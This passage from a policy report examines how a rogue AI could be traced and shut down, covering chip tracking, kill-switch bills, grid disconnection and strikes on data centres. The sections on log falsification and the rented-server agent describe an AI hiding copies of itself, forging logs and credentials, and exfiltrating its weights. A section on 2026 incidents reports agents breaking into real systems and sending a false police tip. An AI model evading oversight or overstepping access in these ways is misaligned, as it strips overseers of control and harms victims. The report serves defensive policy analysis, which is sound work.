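The chip industry had opposed the Act. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course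 we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

The text that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits at the customer's site would meet that requirement, so the text would not necessarily lead to timed signals. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is reasonable, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason.

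The Act is more fundamentally limited as a way to stop a misaligned AI because it applies to chips that leave the United States, and the world's largest sites are inside the country. It is also meant to find chips that are in the wrong country, whereas an AI running on its developer's servers, or on a server it had rented from a respectable company, would be using chips that were where they should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar criticism of location tracking as an export control, and argues instead for closer checks on who buys the chips, who resells them and what cloud customers do with them. Those checks matter more than location for stopping a rogue AI, although they would work better alongside a register.

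### Tracing an action back to a running model

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that anyone issuing a shutdown order first has to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who can carry it out. Victims usually see only the last of the steps between the source and themselves.

Suppose that a hospital discovers an intruder in its network and suspects an AI agent. An investigation might go as follows:

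1. The hospital's logs contain the network address from which the intruder connected. It belongs to a machine at a hosting company.
2. The hosting company finds out who rents the machine and what else it connects to. If the machine holds only agent software, it must be exchanging messages with a model somewhere else. Encryption hides the content of those messages but not the address at the other end.
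3. If that address belongs to an AI company, its staff can look up which account was sending requests at the time, search any stored conversations for the hospital's name, and see which data centre produced the answers.
4. If the address belongs to a rented server with its own accelerators, the model may be running right there. The rental company knows which building the server is in, who the customer is and how they pay.

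Each step depends on a different organisation, perhaps in a different country, that must have kept the records and be willing to search them. Investigators of ordinary cybercrime take the same steps and often get stuck at the second.

Investigators can also look at the workload. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, drawing close to full power for weeks and exchanging huge amounts of data. Intelligence agencies could look for that pattern in network traffic. Inference is much less distinctive. A copy of Kimi K3 producing 111 tokens a second for one user would send out about 40 megabytes of text in a day, less than many people use on a short video call. Its power use would look like that of any other busy server.

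### When the system falsifies records

When the suspect is an AI system with access to the computers that keep a company's logs, investigators cannot safely assume that those logs are accurate, as most investigators can.

| Evidence | How a deceptive system could spoil it | What it could not easily change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Delete or alter entries | Copies already sent to separate machines |
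| Payment and customer records | Use a false identity or somebody else's account | The bank's record of the payment |
| Network addresses | Route its traffic through other machines and wipe their logs | Records that network carriers keep |
| Workload patterns | Report false usage, or label its work as another job | The electricity the chips draw |

A system can falsify only the records it can reach, so one that has escaped to a rented server can't change the bank's or the rental company's records unless it breaks into their systems too. The main problem in tracing it is then its false identity. AISI found by 2025 that models were already fairly good at passing simplified versions of a financial company's identity checks.

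When a system runs inside its developer's own data centre, the developer knows which building it is in, but the logs that show what it is doing may be on machines that the system helps to run. The system might, for example, start an extra copy of itself on the developer's chips and record the job as routine testing. The developer would then not know about the copy, even though it fully controls the building.

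Checking the totals would probably not expose such a copy. Colossus 2 has enough power for about 66,000 eight-chip servers, and an extra copy of K3 could run on just one. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a site that size would have about 250 unexpected interruptions a day, so one server not doing its recorded job would go unnoticed among the faults. Comparing each server's recorded work with its measured activity could find that server.

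Those measurements are useful only if they come from equipment that the AI can't influence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes such equipment so that rival states can check on each other. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors outside the chips would measure the chips' power draw. If a log shows a server as idle while a separate meter shows it drawing 14 kilowatts, someone should inspect it. A developer could install similar equipment to watch its own models. The equipment would be much less useful for identifying what a busy server was computing, because a harmful inference job uses power in much the same way as a harmless one.

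If the logs are unreliable but the operator is certain which building the system is in, the operator can still switch off everything there. Precise tracing matters most when that would be too disruptive, or when the system could be in any of several buildings.

### The incidents of 2026

Several real cases from 2026 show how long tracing takes when the AI is not trying to hide. In each case, a closed model acted on somebody else's computers. A closed model's weights stay with its developer and the developer's cloud partners, so the instances would have been running on those companies' servers, wherever the victims were.

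| Model | What it acted on | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, June | A data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | The government did not hear of it until September |
| OpenAI agents, July | Hugging Face's infrastructure | OpenAI recognised them as its own after four days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, July | A Philadelphia police website | About two months before detection and reporting |

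The two cases involve different kinds of delay. In the Medicare case, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the news took three months to reach the victim's government, though somebody at OpenAI may have known earlier. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. The police case is closer to a failure of detection. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), Claude sent the site a false tip about an unsolved murder, the site marked it as spam, and the police later called the two-month delay unacceptable.

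The Hugging Face break-in is the most informative case because it was investigated by both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's defenders could stop the intrusion without knowing whose agents they faced, but only OpenAI could connect the agents to the test that produced them. If OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have alerted it more than a day before the breach, watching its own agents would have been about five days faster than working backwards from the damage.

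Anthropic's cases support the same conclusion. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Somebody who downloaded it would have had little reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's internal test. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

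In each of these cases, the developer controlled the servers, so it could stop the agents once it knew which ones were responsible. The slow part was noticing that something had happened and connecting it to a particular model. Even a 100-megabit connection can copy a terabyte of weights in about a day, so a delay of four days would have given a system that was trying to leave ample time to do so.

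These cases were also easy to trace, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents and the companies' own records were presumably intact. A system that altered logs or routed its traffic through other machines would take longer to trace. However, the developers have improved their monitoring in response, and an incident caught within minutes would have attracted much less attention.

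### Responding before anyone knows who is responsible

RAND has studied what officials would do while the tracing was still going on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In total, about 50 people, including current and former senior officials, played members of the US National Security Council in two-hour sessions.

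The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread through computer systems around the world and were starting to take over factories.

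In every run, the players spent much of the first half trying to work out who was responsible, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China to cooperate quickly in locking down networks.

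The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is a form of compute targeting, and it is easier to reverse than a military response. But the players would still have needed some idea of which data centres to isolate. They also wanted a quick way to find out where an AI agent came from or who owned it, and a way to tell an accident from an attack. Some noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour.

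The exercises are limited as evidence about real crises. RAND wrote the scenario around a loss of control, and the organisers told the players the answer in the second half, so nobody had to work it out. The finding about conflicting responses is more persuasive, because it follows from the options themselves and came up in all four groups. It also means that a mistaken attribution could do more harm than a slow one. The Hugging Face case involved the same uncertainty on a small scale. For four days, the company was under attack by an American developer's test agents and could not rule out a hostile state.

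## Switching off a known facility

Once investigators have traced a misaligned system to a particular building, getting the shutdown ordered and carried out in time is harder than the engineering. In an appendix on emergency shutdowns, Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down AI systems is fairly straightforward technically, provided the systems are only in data centres. Colgan and colleagues are more pessimistic about the United States because they ask who would give the order, who would carry it out and how long that would take. An engineer can switch off a server in seconds, but a court may need days to order it, and a terabyte of weights can be sent out of the building in 13 minutes on a fast connection.

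### From monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues rank six possible responses, ending with the least precise and most costly. "Credentials" here means passwords, access tokens and accounts.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the activity | Developer, or the firm that deploys the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
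| 2. Disconnect from networks voluntarily and cancel credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
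| 6. Cut off the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

Monitoring is still unreliable. Scribner reports that Anthropic tried its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The system never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight in all ten trials. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the detection rate for real misbehaviour could be higher or lower.

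Cancelling credentials can be very precise. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. But the customer presumably has to know about those credentials, and Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

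Shutting down the facility is probably the most dependable step, because the operator can cut the power to a server directly, without relying on the developer or on software that the AI might have tampered with. The difficulty is getting the operator to do it.

Disconnecting a facility from the network leaves the AI instances running but stops them from sending out their weights or acting on other people's computers. It also preserves evidence and is easy to reverse. In a shared building, the owner could unplug one tenant's cables, whereas outside carriers might have to cut off everyone.

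Cutting the grid becomes relevant only if the other steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act because the system is operating autonomously.
- The system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it.
- People cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

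If these four events each had an independent 10% chance of happening, all four would happen together in one of every 10,000 cases. Colgan and colleagues argue that they are not independent, because a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

### An agent on rented servers

Several steps in a shutdown can fail together, as in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case of an agent that breaks into hospitals and utilities from a rented part of a colocation data centre. A firm built the agent from a licensed base model. The firm's licence for the model covers what it may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its servers, so the developer can't shut it down.

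The agent creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. It gives the firm false logs that show nothing wrong. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it.

The building's operator could still switch off the servers, but might see only a tenant that pays its bills and uses a normal amount of power. If a hospital reported that the tenant's AI was attacking it, the operator would have to decide whether to break a contract based only on the hospital's claim. The tenant, relying on false logs, would deny the attack. A court could order the operator to act, and Colgan and colleagues consider going to court the realistic option when private firms won't act voluntarily.

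The system in this example was deliberately chosen to be moderately dangerous. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. They would be less likely to break the law to stop an agent that was robbing a few hundred organisations, even if cutting its power was clearly justified.

The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. They also do not cover an autonomous process inside a computing facility that harms people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but it could come too late.

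### Why a site keeps running without the grid

Data centres are built to keep running through power cuts. When the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly and typically last several minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start and take over. The generators can run until their fuel is gone, which is often a day or two, or longer if deliveries continue.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Incidents on the eastern US grid show how much demand can move to backup power at once. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid on 10 July 2024, and explains that data centres can switch to their own generation within seconds when the voltage dips. In February 2025, about 40 data centres switched to backup power simultaneously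 when a high-voltage line malfunctioned in Virginia. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, according to *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*, a MishTalk blog post relaying a Wall Street Journal report.

An agent that needs only a few servers could last much longer than the usual fuel estimates suggest:

*hours of backup = energy available from the stored fuel ÷ power the site is using*

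A 10-megawatt site with 48 hours of generator fuel can produce 480 megawatt-hours. If the operator saves fuel by switching off nine-tenths of the load, the rest can run for somewhat less than 20 days, because generators are less efficient at low load. The remaining megawatt would be enough for about 50 eight-chip servers and their cooling, and one such server can hold a near-frontier model. An operator who didn't know which servers the agent was using could easily leave them on.

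Anyone who can make the operator stop the generators can also make the operator switch off the agent's servers. Cutting the grid supply is therefore mainly a way to pressure an operator who refuses to cooperate, and it takes days to work. It would be more effective at sites with little backup power, which may include some training clusters, since a training run can resume from its last saved state after a power cut.

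Some data centres also generate much of their own power in normal operation. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion of SpaceXAI's Colossus. To cut the power to such a site, authorities would have to stop its gas supply as well.

Suddenly disconnecting a very large site could also endanger the grid, which must balance supply and demand. In February 2025 the grid operator had to act quickly when the Virginia data centres disconnected. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle uses 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, over two-thirds of the demand lost in July 2024. Reducing a site's demand gradually would be safer for the grid but would give the AI more time.

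From June 2027, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from Virginia to Illinois, will disconnect data centres of 50 megawatts or more during power shortages, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. It will usually give between 30 minutes' and a few days' notice. This could give utilities useful practice at disconnecting data centres, but operators can respond by switching to diesel, which relieves the grid and leaves the AI running.

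### Narrow and broad interventions

Feldgoise and colleagues classify off switches into three levels, according to whether they act on chips and buildings, communications networks, or software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations technically able to carry out a shutdown. An owner may not be the company that developed the AI. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. The software example is MuleSoft's product.

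| Level | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect an entire data centre |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections among many addresses |
| Software | Halt one agent | Halt a company's whole account |

Broader actions tend to cause more collateral damage. At Runpod's rental price, switching off one B300 server for a day loses about $1,700 worth of computing, while switching off a site as large as Colossus 2 for a day loses about $114 million worth. That doesn't include the losses of customers who depend on the site.

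Different incidents therefore need different measures. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the criminal's internet address, account or agent software. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, more organisations may need to work together and combine several broader measures.

Feldgoise and colleagues compare these switches to the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A refinery's sensors can check pressure or temperature against a known limit, but nobody has a comparable gauge for misalignment, so an AI shutdown would usually depend on the judgement of a person or another AI.

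Someone also has to check that the shutdown worked, by reading a separate power meter or sending an engineer into the server room, since the AI could have falsified its own logs.

### Chips that need permission to run

An off switch could also be built into the chip. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggests a "keep-alive" signal. Each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

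The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a related "operating license" for chips in 2024, which Scribner describes. A simple version could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a cryptographic key for recognising genuine licences. The chip can check a licence but can't create one.
2. A licensing authority issues a digitally signed licence for that chip, valid for a fixed time or amount of computation.
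3. The chip checks the signature and runs.
4. The owner asks for a new licence before the old one expires. If the authority refuses, the chip stops when the old one runs out.

An AI could defeat an ordinary remote off switch by blocking the signal. If a chip needs a licence to run, the authority stops it by withholding permission, so blocking the messages would only make the chip stop sooner.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip. A chip with a 30-day licence could run for up to 30 days after the authority decides not to renew it, and for 15 on average. A one-minute licence allows one minute at most, in which only 75 gigabytes of data could leave at 10 gigabits per second. However, short licences make honest users depend heavily on the licensing service. A service that worked 99.9% of the time would be down for 43 minutes in an average month. A single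 outage of that length would stop every chip with a one-minute licence, but most chips with one-day licences would keep running.

A licence also applies to a chip, not to the model running on it, so the authority would have to know which chips the model was using or refuse licences for every chip in a building or region.

The technology is partly available. According to Scribner, versions of such licensing already exist, but CNAS thinks they would have to become much harder to circumvent. Barnett and colleagues give a high readiness rating to data-centre-level controls, including chip kill switches. They give controls that rely on special hardware features a low rating, the same as for location tracking built into chips. It is therefore feasible now to install an off switch in a cooperative operator's building, but not one that works against the chip's owner.

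Even a well-designed system would have gaps. Accelerators already installed would need new firmware or extra hardware. CNAS says countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip includes the mechanism. A manufacturer outside the agreement could sell chips that work without a licence to anyone. An AI or a thief that obtained the authority's signing key could issue its own valid licences.

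Governments and criminals could also abuse the licences. A government that controlled them could switch off a foreign country's chips in a trade dispute, and an attacker who disabled the licensing service could stop every user's chips, including those of hospitals and banks. Dividing the signing key among several institutions would make abuse harder. But if they all had to approve every renewal, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing.

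### What officials could order in December 2026

No federal bill requiring an AI kill switch had become law in the United States by early December 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left it subject to state laws and general statutes. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Ted Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of an export law in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

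The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. The bill would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, remove users' access and shut the system down.

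The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after a "covered incident", and would first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Outside structured testing, any of the following would count:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
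- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The response would have to be proportionate. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

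The power to issue orders quickly would be less useful if the government didn't know about an incident. The bill would give companies up to 15 days to report one, though the Department of Homeland Security might hear about it sooner from victims or the press.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems in the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic case, but its text does not clearly cover either. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, and the bill excludes incidents during testing. Officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents had left the controlled environment, but OpenAI could dispute that. In the Anthropic case, the government was concerned about the models' hacking abilities. Those abilities alone would not be a covered incident, so the bill would not have allowed a shutdown order.

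The Act would also help little with the agent in the colocation building. A mid-sized firm probably wouldn't earn $500 million from its agent, so the Act would not cover it. The government could send an order to the original developer, but the developer has no control over the agent. Neither the building's operator nor the electricity company would receive an order, because the Act covers only companies that offer AI systems. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals more generally for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

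Other proposals are moving slowly too. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican from New Jersey, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. According to his release, published by Targeted News Service, it would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues include a Senate bill, S. 5417, among recent proposals of this kind. Earlier in September, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his own AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can stop. The Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

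Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. The order does not provide a switch that is ready to use.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in the same month. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the decision, and its headline quotes the argument that Britain would still be vulnerable to systems created in the United States. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a national switch for protection against foreign systems, but a weaker objection to having one, because a British switch could still stop a system running in a British data centre.

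The people who can act fastest are therefore mostly private employees.

| Who | What they could do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pause or withdraw its own model | At OpenAI, within 30 minutes of an alert unless staff find a false alarm |
| Data-centre operator | Switch off servers in its building | Minutes, once it decides to act |
| Commerce Department | Restrict access to a model through export controls | Depends on how the company complies |
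| Court | Order an operator or utility to act | Possibly too slow to prevent copying |
| Homeland Security, if the AI Kill Switch Act passes | Order a large AI company to limit or shut down its system | No fixed deadline, but an appeal would not delay it |
| PJM, from June 2027 | Disconnect large data centres during power shortages | Usually 30 minutes' to a few days' notice |

### The argument over preparing for a shutdown

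Supporters point out that companies currently have no legal duty to keep a working off switch. Michael Vermeer's observation about incentives strengthens their case, since a company that loses money and customers by shutting down may wait too long. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that reliable controls would let developers release products faster and in more sensitive markets, just as good brakes let a car go faster. If he is right, developers would offset some of the switch's safety benefit by taking more risks elsewhere.

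Even without new laws, a developer and its cloud partners can list every place where a model runs, agree who may order a shutdown and practise carrying it out. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". Practice might reveal a forgotten group of servers before a real shutdown is needed.

Barnett and colleagues also recommend preparing for copies elsewhere. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check their customers' identities more strictly to make it harder for an escaped system to obtain money and servers. Defenders could look for software weaknesses in advance, and publicity campaigns could discourage people from cooperating with a rogue AI.

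Such powers could also be misused. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control partly supports this concern, because it would cover an AI that disobeys its operator in a high-stakes setting, and an ordinary malfunction could look much the same. A government that disliked a company might use a minor fault as an excuse to shut down its main product.

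As safeguards, the Act requires orders to be proportionate, requires a report to Congress, and lets companies go to court. But the first appeal is to the official who gave the order, and a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it would limit the damage while allowing officials to act at once.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, which go well beyond an emergency switch, would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They argue that limited oversight now could avoid much more intrusive controls after dangerous systems have spread. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already expects such systems to arrive.

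False alarms are a more routine problem. If a company's monitoring checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in every 100,000, it will produce ten false alarms a day. Pausing ten sessions for half an hour would cause little disruption, but shutting down a data centre ten times a day would be unworkable. OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" is therefore easier to defend for single agents than for whole sites. An attacker might also fake an incident to make a company switch off AI systems that were defending its network.

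Human review reduces these errors but takes time, and Nitzberg notes that the people in charge might have to decide before they have all the information. The risk of waiting depends on what the system can do in the meantime. Staff could cut a suspicious agent's outside connections at once and investigate before switching anything off. This would stop the weights from leaving while staff decided, though a false alarm would still interrupt some work.

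A harder problem is that other organisations depend on the same servers. In the colocation example, the agent's neighbours might include a hospital's records system or a bank. Cutting the building off from the grid would leave all the tenants sharing a limited supply of generator fuel. Switching off only the agent's servers would spare the other tenants, but this would require accurate tracing and the operator's cooperation.

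Even a precise shutdown could disrupt a hospital if the dangerous system is a widely used model that the hospital relies on. The Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Barnett and colleagues also want fail-safe mechanisms in power grids, stock markets and supply chains to stop one failure from causing others.

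An earlier version of the model would help only if it didn't have the same fault, and a backup from another company would need enough spare servers to take on the work. Users would also need notice to switch over safely. The Act would require the company to tell users about a shutdown order as far as practicable, but a warning sent too early could also reach the AI, since many users let it read their email.

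## Destroying compute by force

If a data centre's operator refuses to switch off a dangerous AI system and the local government won't intervene, another state could attack the building with weapons such as drones or missiles. This is called a kinetic strike. The two best-known proposals for kinetic strikes on AI aim to keep states from building a dangerous system, rather than to stop one that already exists and may have copied itself.

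### The 2023 airstrike proposal

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause their largest experiments for six months. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay in Time magazine, argued that this was far too little. It called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

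"Rogue" here describes a data centre that breaks the ban, not an AI that has escaped control. The case for bombing it has four premises:

1. Anyone who builds superhuman AI with today's understanding will kill everyone, and there will be no second attempt.
2. Learning to make such AI safe could well take 30 years or more, so a short pause would not help.
3. Other states can detect a forbidden project and can stop it by destroying its data centre.
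4. Extinction is so much worse than war that the members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent it.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by a MIRI researcher, identifies the third premise as the key assumption. This premise is that outsiders can monitor and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that interrupting it there would prevent smarter-than-human systems.

Much of the argument over the Time essay on the forum LessWrong was about the size of the risk. One reader put the chance of ruin at about 1%, and thought the proposal deranged at that level but not at 50%. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million.

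The third premise may matter more than the exact probability. Suppose a strike has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected death toll is 20 million. Counting only people alive today, the strike would save about as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, which even the 1% reader might accept. But this holds only if the strike prevents the catastrophe. A strike that postpones it by a year helps only to the extent that people use the year to make AI safer.

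### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument goes as follows:

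1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons that let it dominate its rivals, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. If that state lost control of the system instead, the system would threaten everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way.
3. Sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one.
4. Rivals will therefore disable any project that seems close to giving one state such power.
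5. Because every state expects this, none will race for superintelligence alone.

They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

Kinetic strikes, which are physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, come late in a series of escalating measures. States would begin with espionage, then covertly sabotage training, then launch open cyberattacks, and only then turn to kinetic strikes. The final step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary", because cyberattacks can do serious damage with less diplomatic fallout.

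Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make the stand-off more stable. States would explain in advance how they would escalate, allow inspections, and build large data centres far from cities. Because the threat works only while the data centres remain vulnerable, states would also agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of force to bring about an agreement, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first and then force against anyone who broke it.

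### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reduces the theory to three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China makes the threats.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
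| China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these figures, which are one researcher's judgement, gives about 25%. The second claim also covers cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which Delaney considers much more likely than missiles, so the chance of a successful kinetic campaign is well below 25%.

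Critics doubt that states could tell when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, which is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the equivalent for AI could be thousands of AIs doing AI research without human involvement. The MIRI essay objects that reacting at that point would be very late, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify a war. Inspections would help, but a rival would accept them only under threat, and the threat isn't credible until someone can see what the rival is doing.

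Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague threats work too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested that limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a problem that better monitoring would not solve. A state that obeys the threat gives up its AI programme, while one that defies it might lose the programme to an attack but might also succeed. If losing the programme is the only penalty, a state that defies the threat ends up little worse off than one that obeys, and it has a chance of winning. An attacker could change this by making failure nearly certain or by threatening something besides the programme. The MIRI essay expresses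 doubt that sabotage can guarantee failure and describes wider threats as much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race and expose who is racing, but it means accepting that the race might continue. According to the MIRI essay, this tended to happen in tabletop exercises, where each side sabotaged the other's projects and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Sabotage, including kinetic strikes, had not stopped development altogether in any game the author had seen, though the sample is small.

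### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

A recent war gives some support to the third step in the MAIM argument, that AI infrastructure is easy to damage. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with drones and missiles across the Middle East. According to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it too.

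Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's strikes on AWS data centres damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and that water from the firefighting caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

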